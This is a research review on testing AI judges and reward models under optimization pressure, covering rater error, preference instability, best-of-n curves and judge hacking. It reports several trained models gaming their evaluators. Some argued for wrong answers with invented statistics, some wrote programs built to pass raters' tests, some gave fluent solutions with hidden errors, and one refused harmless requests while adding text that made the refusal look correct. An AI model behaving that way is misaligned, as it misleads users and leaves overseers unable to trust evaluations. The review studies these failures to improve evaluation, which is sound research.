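Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this figure alone doesn't prove a bias. In a separate test, though, a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. An evaluator trained on such ratings would learn to penalize refusals more than factual errors.

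### Raters misled by trained models

In the example, the raters keep the same habits but are wrong more often because the outputs change. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model.

In one task, the policy answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the policy wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or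 after training. Untimed human readers provided the correct verdicts for the questions, and extensive tests provided them for the programs.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Rater error, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
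| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models' outputs were correct. On the questions, raters judging the policy trained with the task-specific reward model ended up doing worse than chance. The raters were not putting in less effort. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the models were trained than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

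The programming reward would have done well in an ordinary meta-evaluation. Wen and colleagues had noticed that raters mostly tried a few simple test cases, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, only slightly below the raters' correlation of 0.63 with one another. True correctness had a correlation of just 0.49 with the verdicts, so the crude reward agreed with the raters better than a perfect checker would have. Policies trained on it wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed others. On the question-answering task, policies learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics.

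Premise 3 therefore seems to apply to people as well. The raters' error rate on outputs from before training did not limit their error rate on outputs from after training.

Wen and colleagues presented the effect as a product of standard training, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. If a policy cannot find the right answer and its reward model cannot recognize it, training can improve little besides how persuasive the policy sounds.

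Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer policy, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. The policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the passages again, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer policy or the reasoning step also mattered. The researchers did not repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings. About a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in programming.

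The original researchers reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs, and that they withheld the passage deliberately to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the setup typical of a developer who wants correct answers. The criticism greatly weakens the question-answering results as evidence of how often RLHF misleads people, but it does not affect the finding that hurried raters accepted more of the wrong answers once a policy had learned to argue for them. The criticism applies less to the programming result, but that result comes from only ten raters and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

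The cause appears to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded policies for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policies' wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

Later work found related changes in what trained models write. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent, and in a simulated marketplace it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model played the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey court and was rewarded only for how far it moved a juror's belief. Training made it fabricate evidence more often, and its use of misleading strategies grew most when the juror was hard to persuade. Both findings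 are about the models' outputs, not the raters' error rates, so they support the proposed mechanism but do not replicate the human study.

### Ratings without a stable preference

In those experiments a right answer existed. For many of the preferences used to train reward models, it may be unclear whether the rater had any settled view to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They sort ratings into four types:

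- A *non-attitude* is a rating from someone with no preference about the content.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a flaw in the task or from careless reading.
- A *genuine preference* stays roughly the same over time and across wordings.

Random disagreement among raters lowers the correlation that an evaluator can reach. But if the wording or order of presentation biases raters consistently, an evaluator can learn the same bias, which raises its agreement with them. High agreement would then show only that the evaluator had learned how the questionnaire affects people.

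The proposed tests check whether a rater's answers stay the same when they should. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of presentation, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with language models, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person scored an exchange in which "Hello" was answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

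The researchers classified 44 of the PRISM cases in which the exchanges were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each type is among all ratings, because all 44 cases involved inconsistent ratings. The classification is also a matter of judgment, since a rater who scores a greeting at both 10 and 100 may simply have been careless.

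Inconsistent raters can change the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters judged prompts to be 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors do not cancel out, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. A person who rates every prompt close to 100 is automatically consistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better reward models is an open question.

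The tests also can't detect when raters understand the question differently. If one person always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass. An evaluator trained on their combined ratings would learn a mixture of the two meanings that neither rater had in mind.

### Assessing judges without human labels

Researchers can apply the same kind of test to AI judges without any human ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark for this called SAGE, which contains 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers twice, with the order within each pair reversed the second time.

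SAGE reports two measures. *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict depends on which answer comes first. *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make them all fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever answer comes first. Its instability is 0, but its violation score is 2, because reversing the verdict on C and A in both orders would produce the ranking A, B, C.

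The six answers in the easy version of SAGE come from models of very different ability, while those in the hard version all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes the task similar to best-of-n. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Asking a judge to write its own criteria before comparing answers reduced instability by 16 percent. People were inconsistent too, with an instability of 0.33 on complex tasks, compared with 0.5 for a judge that chose every verdict by coin toss.

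This helps find bad judges, because if a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. But consistency is no evidence that a judge is right. A judge that always prefers the longer answer gets a perfect 0 on both measures if no two answers have the same length. A judge that calls every pair a tie also gets 0 on both, as does the evaluator that prefers confident errors.

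Feng and colleagues respond that consistent judges are usually accurate. Among thirteen models, both measures had Spearman correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with results on the established benchmarks RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. That evidence relies on the labels that SAGE was meant to avoid, including LLMBar's human labels. The correlation may also exist only because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Developers who tuned judges for consistency could improve the SAGE scores without making the verdicts more accurate.

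### How the choice of systems favors certain metrics

A meta-evaluation can mislead even when every rating is sound. Translators distinguish *adequacy*, how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, from *fluency*, how natural and grammatical it is. WMT's expert error counts use MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which the total is roughly an adequacy penalty plus a fluency penalty. The penalty that varies more between the rated systems has more influence on the ranking.

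Take two invented pools of systems that share system P. Lower penalties are better.

| Pool | System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | Q | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | R | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | P | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | T | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | U | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

A metric that measures only adequacy orders all three pairs correctly in pool 1 and none in pool 2. A metric that measures only fluency does the opposite. Although the raters and metrics are the same in both pools, a researcher would recommend the adequacy metric after testing on pool 1 and the fluency metric after testing on pool 2.

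Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that WMT's data resemble pool 1, though less extremely. In five datasets from 2023 and 2024, the variance between systems averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. Ranking the systems by adequacy alone matched the full human ranking on 96 percent of pairs, compared with 76 percent for fluency alone. In 26 to 33 percent of pairs, one system scored higher on adequacy and the other on fluency, so a metric can agree with only one of the two ratings.

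Part of this lean toward adequacy is intended, because experts consider many adequacy errors more serious than fluency errors. The rest depends on which systems happened to be in the pool. When Shayegh and colleagues added artificial systems designed to differ in fluency, the adequacy ranking matched the full ranking on only 80 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for the fluency ranking.

In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi argue that such artificial systems are unlike real ones and distort the test. They keep the real systems and give them different weights, as close to equal as possible, to reach a chosen value of

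β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

where σ_a² and σ_f² are the weighted variances of the adequacy and fluency penalties. Pool 1 has a β of 0.96 and pool 2 a β of 0.04. The weights cannot produce every value. β has to lie between the lowest and highest values found in any single pair of systems, so no weighting could make pool 1 reward fluency. The method doesn't determine the right value of β either, because nobody knows the true distribution of translation systems. A developer has to decide how much fluency should count, and a publisher of medical leaflets may want a different answer from a publisher of novels.

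The choice matters when a metric is used as a training target. A metric that won in a pool like the first may be barely sensitive to unnatural phrasing, so training systems on it would do little to discourage such phrasing.

### Better ratings and their limits

Defenders of human evaluation can reply that most of these failures come from poor ratings, and that better methods exist. Translation researchers have the best evidence for this. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators, who could see the whole document, apply MQM to translations from the 2020 WMT contest. The contest's original raters, who included researchers and crowdworkers, had ranked one human translation into German tenth and one into English ninth, below most or all of the machine translations. The professionals ranked them third and second, and placed every human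 translation above every machine translation.

Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' ranking more closely than the original human scores did. A developer who trusted those scores could have rejected a good metric because it disagreed with bad ratings.

Even professionals benefit from a second look. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked translators to revise existing annotations. Translators who reviewed their own annotations added 30 percent more marked errors for Chinese–English and 41 percent more for English–German. Pairwise agreement between separate raters rose from about 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English and from about 0.57 to 0.65 for English–German.

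People who review existing annotations may accept mistakes in them. When Riley and colleagues planted false errors, translators left 13 percent of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 25 percent for English–German, and one translator kept 79 percent. Starting from an AI system's annotations also improved the ratings at no extra cost. But these ratings would be a poor test of that same system, since some of its mistakes would remain in them.

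Where a task has a checkable answer, researchers can measure the raters' errors, as Wen and colleagues did. Many tasks have no such answer, and even experts can disagree about them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages, using shared instructions. Their inter-rater reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually consider 0.40 the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach: one put safety first, another focused on keeping the patient engaged, and the third paid most attention to culture. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds. Training and a common rubric therefore don't guarantee agreement, though three psychiatrists are too few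 to show how divided the profession is.

Even very good agreement with human ratings is ambiguous. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) evaluated human annotators alongside metrics and found that the annotators did not consistently beat the best metrics. A metric that outranks a person on this test agrees more closely with the reference raters than that person does. It may evaluate translations better, or it may have learned those raters' habits.

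Human evaluation of optimized outputs is still a better test than correlation on old ones, because it covers the outputs that selection and training produce. Careful raters would immediately see that output F, the fluent sentence unrelated to its source, is bad, but they might not see that answer B is. Adding more raters who are equally hurried would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. How much such an evaluation proves depends on whether the raters have the time, knowledge and sources to notice the errors that optimization has made common.

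## Testing an evaluator under optimization

To validate an evaluator under optimization pressure, a developer uses its scores to select outputs or train a policy, then measures the quality of the outputs in some other way. The developer starts with weak pressure, increases it beyond the level planned for real use, and compares the results with outputs from before optimization. The result applies only to the combination of evaluator, policy and procedure tested. For example, selecting a policy's answers with a particular reward model might improve their quality up to best-of-64 but reduce it beyond best-of-500.

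Researchers have used five designs for such tests.

| Design | What it shows | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring agreement again on optimized outputs | Whether the evaluator still tells good outputs from bad | A few hundred human ratings | Rare errors |
| Best-of-n at rising n, with an independent check | Where quality stops rising | Many sampled and scored answers | Outputs that appear only with training |
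| A short training run, graded by an independent evaluator | Whether the policy learns to exploit the evaluator | Several training runs | Failures that begin later, and errors that both evaluators share |
| A search for wrongly rewarded outputs | Which errors a policy could exploit | Thousands of sampled outputs | Kinds of error that nobody looked for |
| Human evaluation of the final system | Whether people prefer the result | Full training runs and thousands of ratings | The cause of a failure, and errors that people overlook |

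### Agreement on optimized outputs

The simplest design repeats the usual meta-evaluation after optimization, as Yang and colleagues did with human labels. Zhang and colleagues took their test answers from the training runs and used labels from stronger AI models. These labels are cheaper than human ones, but they include any mistakes those models share.

Overall agreement can rise while an evaluator gets worse at rejecting bad outputs, because optimization also changes how many outputs are good. The numbers in this example are invented.

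| | Before optimization | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are good | 50% | 80% |
| Good outputs that the evaluator accepts | 90% | 95% |
| Bad outputs that the evaluator accepts | 20% | 45% |
| Agreement with people | 85% | 87% |

Agreement after optimization is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87, up 2 points, even though the share of bad outputs that the evaluator accepts has more than doubled. Developers should therefore report the false acceptance rate separately.

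### Best-of-n at rising n

A developer can estimate the whole best-of-n curve from one set of answers. Suppose the evaluator has scored N answers to a prompt, and rank 1 is the lowest score. If one draws n of them at random, the answer with rank *i* wins with probability

C(*i* − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Multiplying each answer's true quality by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected quality of best-of-n.

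As an example, five answers have true qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 30, listed from the lowest evaluator score to the highest. The evaluator ranks the first four correctly but overrates the fifth. For n = 2, there are ten possible pairs, and the higher-scoring answer is selected from each. The top-scoring answer is selected from four pairs, the next from three, the next from two and the next from one, so the expected quality is (4 × 30 + 3 × 80 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 40) / 10 = 52.

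| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 46 | 52 | 48 | 40 | 30 |

A developer who tested only n = 2 would approve this evaluator, and one who tested only n = 5 would reject it.

Frick and colleagues drew such curves up to n = 32 for prompts whose answers a program can check. On a set of programming problems, quality peaked and then fell for many of the reward models, even at this modest level of optimization. The researchers recorded each curve's highest point and its value at n = 32, because a gap between the two means that selection has gone past the peak. Another possible measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that selection achieves.

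Selection only chooses among answers the original policy already gives. An output the policy produces once in a million attempts will rarely appear in a best-of-1,000 test, but training could make it common. A good best-of-n curve is therefore much better evidence that an evaluator will work for selection than that it will work for training. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the reward models that did best in best-of-16 selection hardly improved the policy when used for PPO training.

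### A short training run

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems for 150 to 250 steps. The only reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A separate program checked the answers, so the study did not depend on a second AI judge. The table shows five of the judges with the smaller policy, which solved 33 percent of test problems before training. Wang set each threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80 percent of correct answers.

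| Judge | Correct answer scored above a wrong one, before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The policies learned to write fluent solutions with mistakes that the judges missed. In one solution, every step was right except the last sum, which gave 31 instead of 41.

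Wang also trained each policy with the correct answer as the reward, a control worth copying. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but the smaller one's by only 2.2, which is within the margin of error. Because even perfect rewards produced no clear gain for the smaller policy in so short a run, its flat accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge is weak evidence against the judge.

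Wang also measured accuracy on new problems, with the policy always choosing its most probable next word. Accuracy on the randomly sampled training answers rose in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and policy, but in the four that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy's samples becoming less random.

A short training run can end before the policy begins to exploit the evaluator. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, using judges that reason before they give a score. Scores from a larger, independent judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply because the policies had learned to exploit both judges, which a 150-step test would have missed.

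### A search for wrongly rewarded outputs

Developers can also look for exploitable errors before they train anything. To measure exposure, Lyu and colleagues tested each judge with worthless answers to 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy. These samples amount to about 5 percent of the answers in one training run. Testing the judges took about 12 of the study's total of about 242 hours of graphics processor time.

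The search covered 14 known patterns, so a judge could pass it and still have a different weakness. Reading a random sample of accepted answers can reveal unknown patterns, but only if they are common enough to appear in the sample.

Searching only for false acceptances could also lead developers to make a judge too strict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compared thresholds for judges that reward answers to factual questions. At the default threshold, the policies learned 7 to 19 wrong answers that the judges rewarded per 100 training questions. A much stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the policies then withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions. Developers who looked only for wrongly rewarded outputs would consider the stricter judge an improvement and miss the withheld answers.

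### Human evaluation of the final system

Frick and colleagues collected votes on the trained policies over six days, with about 2,000 comparisons per model. This gave each model's score a margin of error of about 10 points on the Arena's scale, or about 1.4 percentage points in how often people prefer its answers. The researchers tested only nine reward models because they found the process "exceedingly expensive".

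This design measures what developers ultimately want to know about a chatbot, but they get the result only after they have spent the money. A poor result doesn't show whether the evaluator, the training data or the algorithm caused it, unless the developer has trained comparison systems that differ in only one of these. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluation is also too slow to track a policy during training, and nearly all studies of overoptimization use synthetic gold scores instead.

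### An audit with numbers

Suppose a company wants to train a customer service chatbot with an AI judge that approves or rejects answers. The judge agrees with people on 85 percent of ordinary answers. The company wants to know whether training lowers this to 75 percent, and it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a fall. The number of answers that people must label at each stage is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

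where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agreement rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. With the company's figures,

N = 7.84 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.315 / 0.01 ≈ 247

The company therefore needs about 250 answers from before training and 250 from after. Each should come from a different prompt, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on several answers to one prompt. With 100 answers per stage, as in the test by Yang and colleagues, the company would have only about a 43 percent chance of detecting this fall. Detecting a fall from 85 to 80 percent would take about 900 answers per stage.

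Suppose the judge agrees with people on 212 of the 250 answers from before training and 189 of the 250 from after it. Agreement has fallen by 9.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 16, so the company can be fairly sure that agreement fell but not by how much.

These 500 labels say little about rare flaws, so the company also samples 3,000 answers from the untrained chatbot and has people read every one that the judge approves. They find no worthless answer among them. If a share *p* of all answers were worthless but approved, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

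*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

At 95 percent confidence, the search rules out only flaws that affect more than about 0.1 percent of answers. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers.

Whether 0.1 percent is low enough depends on the use. In the earlier calculation, a flaw that common hardly affected best-of-10 but ruined best-of-1,000. To show by random search that a sample of a thousand has at most a 1 percent chance of containing a flawed answer, the company would need people to read about 300,000 answers and find no flaw. Running best-of-1,000 on 300 prompts and reading only the 300 selected answers would take far less human time. If none is flawed, the same approximation gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1 percent, on the failure rate. The company would still have to generate and score 300,000 answers.

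In training with batches of 256, a flaw in 0.1 percent of answers would be rewarded about once every four steps. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no policy exploited a pattern that began with fewer than about 1.9 rewarded answers per step. By that standard, the chatbot looks safe for a similar run, but those runs lasted only 300 steps and used one small policy. In a few other runs, patterns that began with as few as 0.9 rewarded answers per step took over later, after another pattern had spread.

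### Objections and replies

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the term "indirect evaluation" for judging a reward model by the policy it produces. They warn that the outcome depends on the algorithm, the policy's architecture, the computing power and other settings, and that nobody knows which matter most. The process is also noisy. Only one of Wang's four runs with the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached the point where the judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected, and it did so at step 119.

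A developer can reduce this problem by testing the planned policy and algorithm, repeating the run several times, and applying more optimization pressure than planned. But much of the result's dependence on the policy and algorithm is real. Razin and colleagues proved that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another, so no single number could describe how safe a reward model is in general. A correlation coefficient looks more stable only because it ignores the policy and algorithm. Casper and colleagues classify the difficulty as one that better methods could solve, not as a fundamental limit.

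The independent evaluator may also share the errors of the one under test, as translation metrics often do. In the clearest example, from Liu and colleagues, a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that made the refusal look correct. The independent judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

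The training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which probably helps explain why the same trick worked on both. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge without that reasoning, it agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well (0.851 instead of 0.859). But policies trained with this judge got high scores only from it, so checking them with gpt-oss-120b exposed the problem. A check is therefore more useful if it has no connection to the training judge. Even that isn't always enough, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no such connection.

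*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* measured how much judges' errors overlap. When one judge rejected a right answer, most of the other judges also rejected it 61 to 88 percent of the time. When that judge accepted a right answer, most of the others rejected it only 16 to 36 percent of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the two figures would be about equal. Agreement between judges is therefore limited evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. The researchers also had people label a small set of mostly difficult cases. The two judges agreed on 23 of these, but the human labels matched their verdict on only 18 of the 23.

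The best protection is a different kind of check, such as an answer key, a program or a human reader. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading outputs, and found it consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. Even a few readings can reveal a common trick. If it appears in 30 percent of outputs, ten randomly chosen outputs will include at least one example 97 percent of the time. Human readers don't remove the problem entirely. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from human approval, so if people also judge the final policy, failures in training and evaluation will be correlated.

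A more practical objection is that testing an evaluator under optimization takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues needed over 500,000 inferences per reward model, and Liu and colleagues needed about 120 hours on 64 processors to train one policy with a reasoning judge. Few developers could do this for every evaluator they consider.

Most developers can use agreement with human ratings on ordinary outputs to narrow the list of evaluators to a few candidates, and reuse the same sampled answers to test all of them. A developer who plans to train a policy anyway can treat the first few hundred steps as the test and continue only if the policy passes. Exploitation often begins early. Within about 50 steps on average, the judge in all 12 of Wang's combinations came to accept 30 percent of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected. The delayed failure in the experiment by Liu and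 colleagues shows that later checks are still necessary, but reading 100 outputs costs very little compared with the training run.

Finally, developers can tune their models to a published pressure test. Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. This is weak evidence of such tuning, because they had only nine reward models, chosen partly for their high scores. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem with benchmarks that closely matched γ, and they recommend using γ to check benchmarks, not as the goal.

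A pressure test is harder to prepare for than a fixed benchmark, because the policy produces new outputs in response to the evaluator's scores. Developers could still train a judge to reject the 14 patterns in a published search without fixing its other weaknesses. Testers can make this harder by keeping some prompts and checks private and replacing them regularly. Frick and colleagues designed the human-preference part of their benchmark so they can collect new votes at any time.

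### When correlation is enough

Once people have rated a set of outputs, researchers can measure how well any number of evaluators correlate with those ratings without training a model. This makes correlation a much easier test to run than an experiment with training, which needs at least one run for each evaluator. WMT tested 48 evaluators by correlation in 2025.

Testing a judge's accuracy before training also screens out poor evaluators. Across Wang's 12 combinations, judges that were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers before training tended to later accept a smaller share of the wrong answers they had initially rejected. The Spearman correlation was −0.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14. In the table of Wang's results, the weakest judge did by far the most damage and the strongest did none. But policies trained with three judges of almost the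 same initial accuracy, 83 to 84 percent, ended up with accuracies between 21 and 30 percent. Malik and colleagues found much the same pattern with PPO.

When a researcher compares systems that nobody has tuned to the evaluator or to a related one, agreement with human ratings on a representative set of systems may be all the evidence they need. The usual statistical precautions still apply, especially when the systems are similar in quality.

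Some evidence also suggests that evaluators chosen for their agreement with human ratings can be good targets for optimization. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that builds an evaluator from about 80 human ratings. A language model proposes criteria for the task, a search adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48, and a regression weights them to predict the ratings. On five tasks with human feedback, the evaluators reached Kendall correlations of 0.15 to 0.38. Without ties, this would mean ordering 57 to 69 percent of pairs correctly.

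Ryan and colleagues then used the method to improve an airline service agent on Tau-Bench, where a program checks whether the agent has completed each task. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 tasks and built an evaluator to predict the program's verdicts, which stood in for human ratings. An optimizer called GEPA then revised the agent's instructions to raise the evaluator's score. After 2,000 trial runs, the agent completed 72 percent (±6 points) of 25 new tasks. Optimizing directly for the program's verdicts gave 68 percent (±11 points), and the original agent completed 60 percent.

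An evaluator selected only for agreement therefore worked as well as the true reward, which is evidence against the claim that such evaluators always fail as optimization targets. But the 4-point difference amounts to one task in 25, and revising instructions is much weaker optimization than changing a model's parameters. The evaluator had also learned from the program's verdicts, which are more reliable than most human ratings. Ryan and colleagues advise having experts look for criteria that match the ratings only by chance, and monitoring the evaluator during optimization.

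No field has an agreed standard for how much evidence each use requires. The experiments and calculations so far suggest these minimums.

| Use of the evaluator | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Ruling out poor evaluators | Agreement with human ratings on ordinary outputs |
| Ranking systems that nobody tuned to it or to a related evaluator | System-level agreement on similar systems, including pairs of similar quality |
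| Ranking systems when some were tuned to it | Human ratings of the tuned systems' outputs |
| Reducing the number of human ratings | Human ratings of a random sample, used to correct the evaluator's bias |
| Best-of-n with n up to about 16 | Recovery on the policy's own answers at the planned n, measured with human ratings or an answer key |
| Best-of-n with larger n | A quality curve that extends past the planned n, and human ratings of about 300 selected answers |
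| Revising a system's instructions | An independent check of the final version on new tasks |
| A short training run | A search for wrongly rewarded outputs, repeated trial runs with an independent check, and about 250 human ratings before and 250 after |
| A long training run | Everything required for a short run, plus human reading of outputs at regular intervals and a human comparison of the final system with the original |
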